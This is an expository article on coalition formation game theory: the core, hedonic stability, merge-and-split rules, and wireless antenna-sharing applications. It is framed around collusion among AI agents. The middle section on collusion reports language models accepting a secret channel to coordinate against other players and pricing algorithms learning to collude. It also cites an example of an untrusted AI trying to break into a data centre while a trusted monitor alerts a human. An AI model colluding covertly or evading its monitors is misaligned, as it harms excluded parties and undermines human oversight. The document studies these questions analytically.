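# Merge-and-split coalition formation and AI collusion: when self-interested agents form stable groups

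## Coalitions, partitions and what makes a group stable

Coalition formation is the part of game theory that studies which groups self-interested agents form and which of those groups last. Economists developed it to study firms, voters and trading partners, and engineers later applied it to communication networks. The same questions now arise for AI agents with separate goals, if they can pool computing power, data or market power. People would welcome some of these groups, such as agents that divide up a long programming job, but others, such as pricing programs that jointly keep prices high, would profit at somebody else's expense.

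A *coalition* is a group of agents that act together, and it can have just one member. A *partition* divides all the agents into coalitions, with each agent in exactly one. The *grand coalition* contains all the agents. A *value function*, v, assigns to each coalition the total payoff it can secure. *Coalitional Game Theory for Communication Networks* (Saad, Han and colleagues, 2009) traces this set-up to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. In its basic form, a coalition's value depends only on its own members. If it also depends on how outsiders are grouped, economists call the effect an externality.

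Most of the theory also assumes *transferable utility*, meaning that a coalition can divide its payoff among its members as it likes, as if the payoff were money. If joining a group makes one member worse off but the others gain more than that member loses, they can compensate the loser so that everyone is better off.

A game is *superadditive* if two separate coalitions never lose total value by joining, so v(A ∪ B) ≥ v(A) + v(B) for any coalitions A and B with no member in common. Saad and colleagues repeat the usual defence of this assumption, that agents who have joined can always go on behaving as they did before. If so, the grand coalition is always worth at least as much as any other arrangement, and the only open question is how to share that value.

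But joining can change how agents behave. Aumann and Dreze began the study of games with a given partition in *Cooperative Games with Coalition Structures* (1974), where they give the example of two farmers who merge their farms and split the income. Each may work less carefully because half the benefit of his effort goes to the other, so output can fall even though they divide the labour better. Joint action may also be expensive to organise, or illegal.

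### Three agents and five partitions

A three-agent game from Apt and Radzik (2006), in *Stable partitions in coalitional games*, shows what happens when superadditivity fails. Any one agent earns 2 alone, any two earn 5 together, and all three earn 6 together. The numbers could represent paid jobs per hour for agents that pool their computers. Two agents complete more jobs together than separately, but a third adds fewer jobs to the pair's total than it would complete alone.

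| Partition | Value of each coalition | Total |
|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3} | 2 + 2 + 2 | 6 |
| {1, 2}, {3} | 5 + 2 | 7 |
| {1, 3}, {2} | 5 + 2 | 7 |
| {2, 3}, {1} | 5 + 2 | 7 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 6 | 6 |

Two single agents worth 2 each gain 1 by forming a pair worth 5. If the pair then takes in the third agent, the total drops from 7 to 6. The total is therefore highest with one pair and one single agent, whichever agent that is.

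One can list every partition of three agents by hand, but ten agents have 115,975 partitions, and computer scientists have worked extensively on how to find the best one. Finding it does not settle whether the agents would stay in it, and in the three-agent game they would not. *On the stability of an Optimal Coalition Structure*, by Airiau and Sen, treats stability as a separate problem.

### The core

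The standard test of whether a group will last is the *core*, the set of payoff divisions under which no group of agents could do better on its own. If the three agents receive x₁, x₂ and x₃, the division is in the core when the members of every possible coalition S together receive at least v(S). This includes coalitions that do not currently exist, which are the ones that make a division unstable.

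The trio has 6 to share, and each agent can get 2 alone, so only a split of 2 each gives no agent a reason to leave alone. But any two agents would then have 4 between them and could get 5 by leaving together, so the core is empty.

The pair plus loner requires the version of the core that Aumann and Dreze defined for a given partition, in which each coalition divides exactly its own value among its members. Agents 1 and 2 share 5, and agent 3 has 2. Suppose the pair splits evenly, at 2.5 each. Agent 3 can offer 2.6 to agent 1 for a new partnership and keep 2.4, which leaves both better off. Agent 2, now alone with 2, can make the same sort of offer to either of the others, and so on without end.

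An uneven split does not help the pair. Aumann and Dreze proved that in the core, interchangeable agents who are in different coalitions must receive the same amount. All three agents here are interchangeable, so agents 1 and 2 would each have to receive 2, the same as agent 3. Those payments total 4, but the pair has 5 to share.

One calculation shows that none of the five partitions is stable. For a partition to be stable, each of the three possible pairs must receive at least 5, for a total of at least 15. Every agent belongs to two pairs, so this total counts each agent twice, and the three agents together must receive at least 7.5. The best partition yields only 7. If the trio were worth 7.5 instead of 6, giving each agent 2.5 would satisfy every coalition.

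Apt and Radzik similarly conclude, without looking at individual shares, that no partition in this game is stable if any set of agents may leave and regroup as it likes. However, the rules may allow only some of these moves. Under the merge and split rules, for instance, only whole coalitions can join and only an existing coalition can break up, so a lone agent cannot draw one member away from a pair.

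Aumann and Dreze discuss a related game in which a lone agent earns 0, a pair 8 and the trio 9. The game is superadditive, so the trio is worth most. Suppose two of the players are at lunch without the third. They can agree at once on 4 each. If they invite the third, they can expect about 3 each. They could offer the newcomer a token half unit, but that is risky because once all three are talking "anything can happen". So the two settle on 4 each and forgo the extra unit the trio would have earned.

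The excluded player could still break up the pair by offering one of them 5 and keeping 3. A partner who is free to leave would accept. The pair lasts only if the third player cannot reach them in time, or if they have made a *binding agreement*, one that is impossible to break or that brings enough punishment to make breaking it unprofitable. Business partners can use contracts and courts for this, but the substitutes AI agents have vary a good deal from case to case.

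### When agents care only about their company

Some groups have nothing to divide, or divide what they have by a fixed rule. Greenberg and Dreze (1980), in *Hedonic Coalitions*, gave each individual preferences over both the goods he consumes and the group he belongs to. A *hedonic game* keeps only the preferences over groups. Each agent ranks the coalitions it could be in and is indifferent to how everybody else is grouped.

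*The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures* (Bogomolnaia and Jackson, 2002) studies four stability tests for hedonic games. The tests differ in who may move and whose consent the move requires.

A partition is *Nash-stable* if no single agent would rather move to another existing coalition or be alone. *Individual stability* rules out only those moves that leave nobody in the receiving coalition worse off, and *contractual individual stability* only those that also leave nobody in the old coalition worse off. In a hedonic game, a partition is in the *core* if no set of agents could form a new coalition that all of them strictly prefer to their current ones.

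Fixing the split in advance makes the three-agent game hedonic. If every coalition divides its value equally, an agent gets 2 alone, 2.5 in a pair and 2 in the trio. A pair plus a lone agent now passes all four tests. Agent 3 would still like a partner, but it can no longer offer agent 1 the larger share that left the core empty, only the 2.5 that agent 1 already has.

The trio also passes the Nash test, but only because an agent that leaves alone still gets 2. Two agents that leave together get 2.5 each, so the trio fails the core test. Checking one agent at a time can miss this kind of break-up.

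A fixed rule could also divide the 5 unequally. Suppose agent 1 gets 2.7 when paired with agent 2, agent 2 gets 2.7 when paired with agent 3, and agent 3 gets 2.7 when paired with agent 1, with the partner getting 2.3 each time. Every pair now contains someone who would do better by pairing with the agent left out.

| Test | A pair plus a loner, equal split | A pair plus a loner, 2.7 to 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
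| Nash | passes | fails |
| Individual | passes | fails |
| Contractual individual | passes | passes |
| Core | passes | fails |

In the partition {1, 2}, {3}, agent 2 gets a payoff of 2.3 but would get 2.7 by leaving agent 1 to join agent 3. Agent 3 would agree, because its own payoff would rise from 2 to 2.3. Only agent 1 would object, and it can block the move only under the contractual test.

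A partition can be individually stable without being Nash-stable if a coalition's members would lose by admitting a newcomer. Suppose the pairs are equal, as before, but the trio gives a payoff of 2.2 to agent 3 and 1.9 to each of the others. Agent 3 would gain by joining agents 1 and 2, so the partition is not Nash-stable. But agents 1 and 2 would each lose 0.6 by admitting agent 3, so the partition is stable if they can refuse.

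Three agents with the same earning power may therefore be stable or unstable as a group, depending on whether they can make side payments, what the sharing rule is, and who can veto a move. For AI agents, these conditions depend on the system they run in, such as whether they have budgets they can spend on one another or whether anyone who finds a channel can join it.

### When a coalition counts as collusion

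The concepts so far don't distinguish a harmless partnership from collusion. *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) proposes a definition based on payoffs rather than intentions. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) restates it by comparing two ways all the agents might behave, a baseline and an alternative. The alternative is *weakly collusive* if there are at least two colluders and at least one victim, no agent is both, and every colluder's expected payoff over time is higher than in the baseline while every victim's is lower. It is *strongly collusive* if both ways of behaving are also Nash equilibria, meaning that no agent could gain by changing only its own behaviour.

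Whether forming a coalition counts as collusion depends on the baseline. If everyone in the three-agent game starts alone with 2, and agents 1 and 2 then pair up for 2.5 each, agent 3 still has 2. No one is worse off, so this is not collusion. If agents 2 and 3 instead start as an equal pair, agent 1 can draw agent 2 away by offering 2.6 and keeping 2.4. Agents 1 and 2 gain and agent 3 drops from 2.5 to 2, which meets the definition of weak collusion, although most people would call it ordinary competition for a partner.

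A 2026 LessWrong post, *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, makes a similar objection. Suppose an untrusted AI tries to break into a data centre, and a trusted monitor notices and alerts a human, who shuts the intruder down. The monitor and the human are better off and the intruder is worse off, so on a literal reading the monitor and the human have colluded. The post concludes that collusion has no neutral definition and that people use the word for cooperation they disapprove of. One commenter proposed that secrecy distinguishes collusion from other cooperation, and someone replied that friends who secretly plan a surprise party are not colluding.

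The objection is sound for ordinary usage, but it matters less when the definition is used for measurement, because an experimenter can name the baseline and the victims beforehand and then check whether payoffs changed as the definition requires. Deciding whether anyone ought to object to the result requires a separate judgement, which cannot be derived from the payoffs.

### Rational players and learned policies

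All the stability tests above assume a player who has a fixed payoff function, knows what each coalition would bring, and makes any permitted move that raises its payoff. A language model, or a pricing program that learned by trial and error, instead has a *learned policy*, meaning behaviour that training produced and that is not guaranteed to maximise any payoff function. For example, Zeng and Rudzicz offered language models a private channel for coordinating against the other players in a game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every time when the offer described the channel as unfair, and accepted the same channel every time when the wording was neutral. Even if the model's payoff includes a dislike of unfairness that the neutral wording did not bring to mind, that payoff depends on phrasing, so the value function is no longer fixed.

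Learned behaviour can also fail to carry over to new conditions. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) took pricing algorithms that had learned to collude and tested them in new environments. Collusion consistently broke down because the algorithms had fitted too closely to the rivals they trained with. Language models can also differ from the rational player by not acting on their plans. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe "collusion on paper", in which agents agree in their messages to collude and then often do something else.

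Such agents may therefore fail to form a profitable coalition. They may also stay in one that the core rules out, because nobody makes an offer that would draw members away. So Zeng and Rudzicz test only for weak collusion, which they can identify from the payoffs without assuming that the models play an equilibrium.

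## The merge-and-split rules and when they lead to one answer

The core and the hedonic tests apply to a partition that already exists. They don't explain how agents who start out alone, or in some other arrangement, would reach it. In Apt and Radzik's simple account of that process, coalitions merge when merging raises their total payoff, and a coalition splits when splitting raises it. *A Generic Approach to Coalition Formation* (Apt and Witzel, 2007) keeps these two moves but lets agents judge improvement by standards other than total payoff.

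The *merge rule* lets any number of coalitions join into one if the agents involved prefer the joint coalition to their current grouping. The *split rule* lets one coalition break into any number of parts if its members prefer the parts. All other agents stay where they are. If the standard is total payoff, coalitions T₁ to Tₖ merge when

v(T₁ ∪ … ∪ Tₖ) > v(T₁) + … + v(Tₖ),

and a coalition consisting of the same parts splits when the inequality runs the other way. If the two sides are equal, the rules allow neither move.

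Suppose one agent earns 2, a pair earns 5 and a trio earns 6. If all three agents start alone, any two can merge, but all three cannot merge at once, because a trio earns no more than the 2 + 2 + 2 they earn separately. Once agents 1 and 2 have merged, they stop there, since adding agent 3 or splitting the pair would lower the total. If the agents start as a trio, they split into a pair and a single agent, then stop.

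So every run of this game ends with one pair and one agent alone, after at most one move. The rules don't determine which agent is left alone, so agents 1 and 2 may end up together only because they found each other first.

### What counts as an improvement

Apt and Witzel call the standard a *comparison relation*. It ranks two groupings of the same agents and must have three properties. It must be *irreflexive*, so no grouping is better than itself. It must be *transitive*, so if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. It must also be *monotonic*, so if changing from B to A is an improvement for one set of agents, it is still an improvement when other agents are included, whether those agents keep their grouping or improve it too.

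These properties guarantee that every run ends. Each merge or split improves the grouping of the agents involved and leaves the other groups unchanged, so by monotonicity the new partition ranks above the old one. By transitivity it also ranks above every earlier partition in the run, so by irreflexivity it cannot be one of them. Since the number of partitions is finite, the run must stop.

The proof fails for some standards that look reasonable. Suppose agents rank groupings by the average value per coalition. Agents 1 and 2 earn 4 each when alone, and agent 3 earns 12. Agents 1 and 2 earn 3 as a pair, and the trio earns 7. If everyone starts alone, the average is 6.67, so the three merge to reach 7. The trio then splits into the pair and agent 3, which raises the average to 7.5. But agents 1 and 2 average 3 together and 4 apart, so they split too. All three are then alone again, and the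 cycle can repeat forever. The last split raises the average for the two agents who make it but lowers the average across all three, which the monotonicity condition is meant to rule out.

Majority rule, under which agents prefer a grouping if more of them gain from it than lose, fails for a different reason. Apt and Witzel give three lists of payoffs for three agents: (2, 3, 0), (1, 2, 2) and (3, 1, 1). Two of the three agents prefer the first list to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. Majority preference is therefore not transitive, so majority votes can also cycle.

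| Standard | Which grouping is better | Comparison relation? |
|---|---|---|
| Total payoff | Higher sum of coalition values | Yes |
| Nash product | Higher product of coalition values | Yes |
| Leximin | Higher value at the first difference, after sorting values from the highest down | Yes |
| Pareto | No agent worse off, at least one better off | Yes |
| Average | Higher average value per coalition | No, not monotonic |
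| Majority | More agents gain than lose | No, not transitive |
| Best (or worst) coalition only | Higher maximum (or minimum) value | No, not monotonic |

The Nash product favours equal values, because for a given sum the product is largest when all the numbers are the same. Leximin usually compares the lowest values first, but Apt and Witzel compare the highest first. In the 2-5-6 game, total payoff and the Nash product both lead to a pair and a loner. Apt and Witzel's leximin leads to the trio, because the trio is worth 6 and no coalition in any other partition is worth more than 5. Applying the same leximin to the agents' individual payoffs, with equal shares, leads to a pair and a loner again. Apt and Witzel prove that ranking by coalition values and ranking by individual payoffs always agree for total payoff, but not in general for the other standards.

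The total-payoff standard assumes that agents can make side payments to one another, since a merger that raises the total may still cut one member's payoff. Agents that cannot do this need a standard based on what each of them gets. Under the Pareto standard, agents merge or split only if at least one of them ends up better off and none ends up worse off, so none of them has a reason to block the move.

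Aumann and Dreze's lunch game, in which a lone agent earns 0, a pair 8 and the trio 9, shows how the total-payoff and Pareto standards differ. By total payoff, a pair always takes in the third agent, since 9 is more than 8 + 0. With equal shares and no side payments, the two insiders would drop from 4 to 3 each, so under the Pareto standard they refuse. If the trio forms first, two of its members could earn 4 each by leaving as a pair, but the third would fall from 3 to 0, so the Pareto standard forbids the split. Under that standard, either the pair or the trio can last, depending on which forms first.

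Saad, Han and colleagues (2009), in *Distributed Coalition Formation Games for Secure Wireless Transmission*, use the Pareto standard for radio users who cannot transfer payoff. They point out that users who have agreed to merge can then split only if all of them approve. This strongly protects a member whom the others would like to drop. If agents can in fact leave without their partners' approval, the Pareto split rule makes their coalitions look more durable than they are.

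None of these standards prescribes how a coalition should divide its payoff. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Split-Merge Dynamics for Shapley-Fair Coalition Formation*, object that the framework has no mechanism for settling conflicts between efficiency and fairness. They replace the split rule with one based on the *Shapley value*, the average amount an agent adds to a coalition over all the orders in which the members could have joined. An agent whose Shapley value is negative has to leave. The others stay together if none of them has a negative value in the smaller coalition. Otherwise, the coalition breaks up into single agents. Two coalitions merge whenever that raises their total payoff.

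This fixes one problem but can keep a coalition together when splitting would raise the total. In the 2-5-6 game, the first agent to join a trio adds 2, the second 3 and the third 1, so each agent's Shapley value is 2. Nobody is a burden, so under Zhu and Han's rule a trio stays together with a total of 6, although a pair and a loner would earn 7. Zhu and Han intend their rule to remove agents who are a burden to a coalition and to leave alone any inefficiency that comes from coordination overhead.

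### Where a run can stop

A partition is *merge-and-split-proof* if neither rule applies to it. Every run ends in such a partition. When agents compare partitions by total payoff, the partition with the highest total is always merge-and-split-proof, so every game has at least one. Some agents may still be discontented with a merge-and-split-proof partition.

In the 2-5-6 game, for example, when agents 1 and 2 are paired and agent 3 is alone, agent 3 can still lure agent 1 away with a better offer. That would turn {1, 2}, {3} into {1, 3}, {2}, which is neither a merge nor a split. The agents can't get there in two permitted moves either, because they would first have to form the trio or split into three single agents, and both would lower the total from 7 to 6.

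A run can also stop at a partition that doesn't have the highest possible total value. Apt and Radzik describe a game with four agents in which agents 1 and 2 earn 1 as a pair, agents 1 and 3 earn 2 as a pair, and every other coalition earns nothing. If agent 1 merges with agent 2 first, the run stops with a total of 1 instead of 2, because adding agent 3 to the pair or splitting it would reduce the total to zero.

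An agent that looked ahead would avoid this by turning agent 2 down and waiting for agent 3. Merge-and-split agents can't do this, because the merge rule makes them take any improvement on offer. They are what Ray and Vohra (2013), in their survey *Coalition Formation*, call *myopic* players, who consider only the immediate effect of a move, as opposed to *farsighted* ones, who consider where it will eventually lead.

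More flexible rules would help in some games. Suppose agents 1 and 2 earn a total of 3 as a pair, and every other coalition earns 1 per member. The partition {1, 3}, {2, 4} has a total of 4 and neither rule applies to it, although {1, 2}, {3, 4} would yield 5. Apt and Radzik consider a *transfer* rule, which moves some members of one coalition to another, but any such move here leaves the total at 4. An *exchange* rule would let agents 2 and 3 swap places, which raises the total to 5.

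The exchange rule also fails in a slightly larger game. Suppose there are six agents, where agents 1, 3 and 5 earn 4 together and every other coalition again earns 1 per member. If the agents are in the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}, no swap between two pairs raises the total, because agents 1, 3 and 5 are all in different pairs. Apt and Radzik conclude that only a rule permitting any regrouping is certain to find the best total. Such a rule would lose the simplicity that made merging and splitting attractive, and it is hard to see how agents acting separately could carry it out.

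### When every run ends in the same place

Apt and Radzik therefore looked for games in which merging and splitting are enough. They used a more demanding kind of stability. A partition is *D_c-stable* if no set of agents, drawn from any coalitions, would prefer to leave and regroup among themselves. The comparison covers only the agents who leave. It weighs the value of their proposed grouping against the value they would have if they stayed divided as they are in the current partition, without counting the partners they leave behind.

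One does not have to check every possible departure. With total payoff as the standard, a partition into coalitions P₁ to Pₖ is D_c-stable in the sense the theorem needs if and only if it meets two conditions:

- *Joining pays inside each coalition.* For any two groups A and B that have no member in common and belong to the same coalition, v(A ∪ B) > v(A) + v(B).
- *Cutting across coalitions does not pay.* For any group T with members from more than one coalition, v(T ∩ P₁) + … + v(T ∩ Pₖ) > v(T). The terms on the left are the values of the pieces into which the partition divides T, and any empty piece counts as zero.

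For another comparison relation, "better" replaces "greater than" and the conditions otherwise stay the same.

The pair and the loner in the 2-5-6 game meet the condition on joining, since 5 is more than 4. They fail the condition on cutting across, because agents 1 and 3 come from different coalitions and earn 5 as a pair but only 2 + 2 separately.

If a D_c-stable partition exists, every run of merges and splits ends there, whatever the starting point or order of moves. Suppose a run has stopped at some other partition. Then at least one coalition of the D_c-stable partition, call it B, is missing from it. The rest of the argument depends on where the members of B have ended up.

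The members of B may be divided among several coalitions that contain nobody else. These coalitions can merge, because inside B joining is better than staying apart. Otherwise, at least one member of B is in a coalition with outsiders. That coalition cuts across the D_c-stable partition, so it would be worth more in pieces and can split. Either way a move is still possible, which contradicts the assumption that the run had stopped. Since every run stops somewhere, it must stop at the D_c-stable partition. This partition is also better than every other, so it has the highest total payoff when total payoff is the standard.

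The argument fails if the conditions allow ties. In the game where agents 1 and 2 earn 3 as a pair and all other coalitions earn 1 per member, the partition {1, 2}, {3, 4} meets both conditions with "at least" in place of "greater than". But agents 3 and 4 gain nothing by being together, so a run can stop at {1, 3}, {2, 4} instead. Apt and Radzik's basic definition of D_c-stability allows such ties, and they call the version that excludes them "strict". Apt and Witzel use the strict version throughout but omit the word "strict".

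The conditions are sufficient for a unique outcome but not necessary. Apt and Radzik give a game in which four agents earn 6 together, the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4} earn 4 each, the pair {1, 3} earns 3, and any other coalition earns 1 per member. Agents 1 and 3 earn more as a pair than as two single agents, so the partition {1, 2}, {3, 4} is not D_c-stable. Yet every run ends in that partition. If agents 1 and 3 pair up while the others stay alone, the total is 5, so all four can merge to earn 6 and then split into {1, 2} and {3, 4} to earn 8.

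That game also shows how D_c-stability differs from the core. With equal shares, agents 1 and 3 already get 2 each with their partners, so they would lose by leaving for a joint payoff of 3. The division is in the core. The D_c test instead compares that 3 with the 1 each agent would earn alone, and so wrongly treats leaving as a gain.

It can also err in the other direction. In Aumann and Dreze's lunch game, joining always raises the total payoff, so the trio is D_c-stable and every run by total payoff ends there. But the core of that game is empty, because any two members who receive less than 8 between them would do better by leaving as a pair, and the trio's total of 9 is not enough to give every pair 8. The D_c test doesn't detect this because two agents who leave the trio together are still together, which the test counts as no change in their grouping. Apt and Witzel acknowledge this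 limitation, noting that their agents don't care about the presence of outsiders in their coalitions. A prediction from the uniqueness theorem is therefore safest when one can also find a division of payoff that gives nobody a reason to leave.

### Four agents from two vendors

Suppose two software vendors each run two AI agents, and agents from the same vendor work together more smoothly, perhaps because they use the same tools. An agent alone earns 2, a pair from the same vendor earns 5, and a mixed pair earns 3. Any group of three earns 6 in total, and all four together earn 9.

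The natural candidate is the partition that pairs the agents by vendor, with a total of 10. Four agents can form eleven coalitions of two or more. Because each vendor has only two agents, one comparison per coalition is enough to check both conditions.

| Coalition | Number of such coalitions | Value together | Value in pieces | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-vendor pair | 2 | 5 | 2 + 2 = 4 | Together |
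| Mixed pair | 4 | 3 | 2 + 2 = 4 | In pieces |
| Three agents | 4 | 6 | 5 + 2 = 7 | In pieces |
| All four | 1 | 9 | 5 + 5 = 10 | In pieces |

Agents from the same vendor do better together, and every coalition that mixes vendors does better split by vendor, so the partition into two vendor blocs is D_c-stable. According to the theory, merges and splits will therefore lead to these blocs from any starting point. Four agents who begin alone, with a total of 8, may form the blocs one at a time, or they may all merge, which raises the total to 9, and then split into the blocs, which raises it to 10. Agents who begin in two mixed pairs, with a total of 6, may separate and then pair up by vendor, or they may all merge and then split by vendor.

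This prediction does not depend on side payments. With equal shares, an agent gets 2.5 in a vendor pair, 2.25 in the foursome, 2 in a trio or alone, and 1.5 in a mixed pair, so both conditions also hold under the Pareto standard. The equal division is in the core as well. For example, two agents from different vendors already receive a total of 5 in their vendor pairs and could earn only 3 by leaving to form a mixed pair.

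A moderate change in the numbers makes the outcome depend on luck again. If a mixed pair earned 4.5, two agents from different vendors would merge when they met, since they earn a combined 4 apart. Two such pairs would earn 9 in total, which splitting would reduce and merging into a foursome would only match. All four agents would do better by swapping partners, but a swap is neither a merge nor a split. The vendor blocs would still be stable once formed, but a run might never reach them.

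In a more familiar example from Apt and Radzik, shops hire companies to deliver their goods. At first, each retail chain has one contract for its shops in all cities. Delivery costs per shop fall as a company serves more shops in the same city, and they are always lower if the shops it serves are in one city. Changing companies costs nothing. If the value of a coalition is the money its members save compared with hiring separately, the partition by city is D_c-stable. Any sequence of merges and splits will break up the chains' contracts and lead to one contract per city.

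The theorem applies without payoffs if agents can rank their groups directly. In one of Apt and Witzel's hedonic games, each agent has a set of friends, prefers groups with more of them, and dislikes any group that includes a non-friend. Every run of the merge-and-split rules then ends with the agents grouped into their circles of friends.

How often the conditions hold depends on how much the agents differ. *Coalitional Game Framework for Multicast in Wireless Networks* (Yadav, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) applied D_c-stability to users who want the same file and can share the cost of sending it to several of them at once. In the paper's calculations, the users did best as one group when their download speeds were similar, and best apart when the speeds varied widely. D_c-stable groups appeared when the variation was moderate.

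### What the rules take for granted

Merge-and-split agents must know the value of coalitions that do not exist yet, and small errors in those values can change the outcome. In the vendor example, if any coalition that mixes vendors earned 0.01 less than its vendor pieces would earn separately, both conditions would hold and every run would end in two vendor blocs. If it earned 0.01 more, every run would end with all four agents together. An outside observer or the agents themselves could easily predict the wrong outcome if they estimated the values from a few trials.

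Some of this knowledge can come from experience. *Learning Cooperative Games* (2015) proves that for any cooperative game, one can use a sample of observed coalitions and their values to find a division of payoff that is likely to be stable. But the guarantee covers only coalitions like those in the sample. If the sample contains no group larger than two, pairs are unlikely to gain by breaking away, but a group of three still could.

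The rules also assume that a coalition's payoff does not depend on how outsiders group themselves. The proof that runs end relies on this, because it treats a move as an overall improvement if it benefits the agents who make it and leaves everyone else's payoff unchanged. If a merger between two firms changes a third firm's payoff, as happens in price cartels, the value function v is not enough to predict where a run will go.

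The value of 5 for a vendor pair also assumes that both agents do the work they agreed to do. Ray (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Coalition Formation*, likewise assumes that agreements bind at no cost, and he adds complete information. He asks whether he believes in these restrictions and replies, "I certainly do not". His defence is that forming a group and enforcing its agreement are separate problems, and that negotiations can go wrong even when enforcement is perfect. This is reasonable for firms with contracts. For agents that cannot punish a partner who cheats, the rules predict only which coalitions would form if agreements were binding.

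Lastly, the agents must be able to contact one another. In slides on their approach, Apt and Witzel suggest adding a network that determines which coalitions are feasible, for instance by allowing only connected agents to form one. This can change the prediction. Suppose the four agents could contact only agents of the other vendor, and could form a coalition only if messages could pass between all its members. Two agents from the same vendor could not form a pair, but a trio or a foursome could still form, with messages between vendor partners going through an agent of the other vendor. The highest total would then be 9, and every run would end with all four agents in one coalition, provided all four could merge at once. If coalitions could join only two at a time, agents that started alone would stay alone, because a mixed pair earns less than its members do apart.

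## Radio transmitters that share antennas

A device with several antennas can send more data than a device with one, in the same time and with the same power. Phones and sensors with a single antenna can make up for this by transmitting as a group, so that their antennas work like those of one larger device. Engineers call this *virtual MIMO*, for "multiple input, multiple output". *A Distributed Merge and Split Algorithm for Fair Cooperation in Wireless Networks* (2008), by Walid Saad, Zhu Han and colleagues, used merge-and-split to work out which devices would form such groups.

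In the model, each user transmits in its own time slot. A coalition pools its members' slots and uses all their antennas in each one. The power limit for a slot is the same however many users transmit in it, so a group can't gain just by using more power.

Before members can transmit together, they have to send one another their data. As Saad and colleagues explain in their 2009 tutorial, each member needs enough power to reach the partner farthest from it, and the partners in between then receive the data too. This power counts towards the limit. If P is the limit and E(S) is the total power that coalition S needs for the exchange, then

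v(S) = the data rate of S as one multi-antenna device with power P − E(S),

and v(S) = 0 if the exchange would use up the whole limit.

A newcomer brings another antenna, but it also has to send its own data to the group, and the existing members may have to transmit farther to include it. Beyond some size or distance, the burden of the extra exchange outweighs the benefit of the extra antenna, so the game is not superadditive. Radio users have to exchange data to act as a coalition, so the usual defence of superadditivity, that agents who have joined can go on behaving as before, doesn't apply. According to the tutorial, the grand coalition forms only in extremely favourable cases, such as a network of two users very close together.

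The 2008 algorithm ranks groupings by total data rate. Members can divide that total in proportion to what each would get alone, by the Shapley value, or by the *nucleolus*, a division that makes the largest complaint of any subgroup as small as possible. This choice doesn't affect which coalitions form under the total-payoff standard, but it does under the Pareto standard, which later versions of the algorithm use. Suppose one user gets 3 alone, its neighbour gets 1, and together they get 5. An equal division would leave the stronger user with only 2.5, so it would refuse to merge, while a proportional division would give them 3.75 and 1.25, so both would agree.

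### How the devices find partners

Saad and colleagues set out the whole procedure in their study of secure transmission, in which eavesdroppers listen in on the users. A user's payoff is its *secrecy rate*, the rate at which its data reach the receiver minus the rate at which the best-placed eavesdropper can pick them up. Users who transmit together can adjust their signals to cancel out at the eavesdroppers' positions, but this takes at least one more user than there are eavesdroppers. With two eavesdroppers, the smallest working coalition therefore has three members.

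The exchange of data now has three costs: it takes half of each slot, it uses power, and the eavesdroppers can overhear it. The payoff of user i in coalition S is

v_i(S) − c_i(S), or zero if that is negative,

where v_i(S) is the secrecy rate that remains after the loss of time and power, and c_i(S) is the rate at which the best-placed eavesdropper overhears the exchange. One user cannot hand part of its secrecy rate to another, so the devices use the Pareto standard.

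Each user starts looking for neighbours by working out how far it could send its data before the exchange used up the power limit. In the simulations, the power needed grows with the cube of the distance. Reaching a partner 500 metres away takes an eighth of the limit, 800 metres takes about half, and one kilometre takes all of it. A coalition considers only partners within range of every member. That area shrinks as the coalition grows, so large coalitions have fewer candidates.

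Next, each coalition in turn considers possible mergers with its neighbours and accepts the first that meets the Pareto standard. When there are two eavesdroppers, users who start alone can merge only in groups of three or more, so an algorithm that merged coalitions two at a time could never make the first merger.

Each coalition then checks whether the same standard allows it to split. The coalitions continue merging and splitting in rounds until neither is possible, and then they transmit. The devices repeat the procedure at regular intervals, because the value of each coalition changes as users move.

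In a simulated network of 15 users and two eavesdroppers, four users close to an eavesdropper had a secrecy rate of zero when they transmitted alone. As a coalition, they reached rates between 0.36 and 1.72. In another coalition, one of the three members started moving away, and after it had moved 0.2 km the three agreed to split. When it had moved about 1 km, it formed a new coalition with two users who had found no suitable partners before. Its rate rose from 0.76 to 1.02, and theirs from 0.26 to 1.76 and from 0 to 0.62.

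### Small coalitions and modest gains

In the 2008 simulations, merge-and-split raised the average user's payoff by 26.4% over acting alone in a network of 50 users. *A Distributed Coalition Formation Framework for Fair User Cooperation in Wireless Networks* (2009) reports gains of up to 40.42%. For secure transmission, the average gain was 25.3% with 45 users in a square 2.5 km across, when partners decoded the data and encoded it again before passing it on. Partners who only amplify what they receive also amplify the noise, and they did about as well as users acting alone.

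Coalitions in the secure network stayed small. With 45 users, the average coalition had about two members, and the largest averaged about six. In one run, the 45 users formed 22 coalitions. Since pairs are useless, each coalition must have had either one member or at least three, so at least 11 users must have been alone. These figures suggest more lone users than Saad and colleagues imply when they describe a number of large coalitions with "a few" users on their own.

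Cooperation helped less when exchanging data took more power. When the researchers raised the signal quality that the exchange required, the power needed to cover a given distance rose about 32-fold, and the gain over acting alone fell from 34.9% to 8.1%. More eavesdroppers also made cooperation harder by raising the minimum size of a useful coalition. With eight eavesdroppers, a coalition needs nine members. Few groups of that size have enough power for the exchange, and the users did no better than they would have alone.

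The coalitions kept changing as the users moved. When 45 users moved at 72 km/h and ran the procedure every 30 seconds, they made about 19 merges and 9 splits per minute. Each round still ended in a merge-and-split-proof partition, but only for the users' positions at the time.

The tutorial also covers *spectrum sensing*, in which unlicensed users listen for a licensed transmitter so that they can use its frequency when it is silent. Pooling what they hear makes them less likely to miss the transmitter but more likely to raise a false alarm, so false alarms, like distance, can limit a coalition's size. In a network of 30 users, coalitions reduced the probability of a miss by up to 86.6% per user while keeping false alarms within a 10% limit.

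That limit caps the size of a coalition. Suppose each user raises a false alarm 2% of the time, independently of the others, and a coalition reports the transmitter whenever any member does. A coalition of five raises a false alarm 9.6% of the time and a coalition of six 11.4%, which exceeds the limit, so no coalition can have more than five members. The cap in the tutorial's model also depends only on the limit and each user's false-alarm rate. Adding users to the network produces more coalitions but does not raise the cap.

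### Why the devices don't look for the best partition

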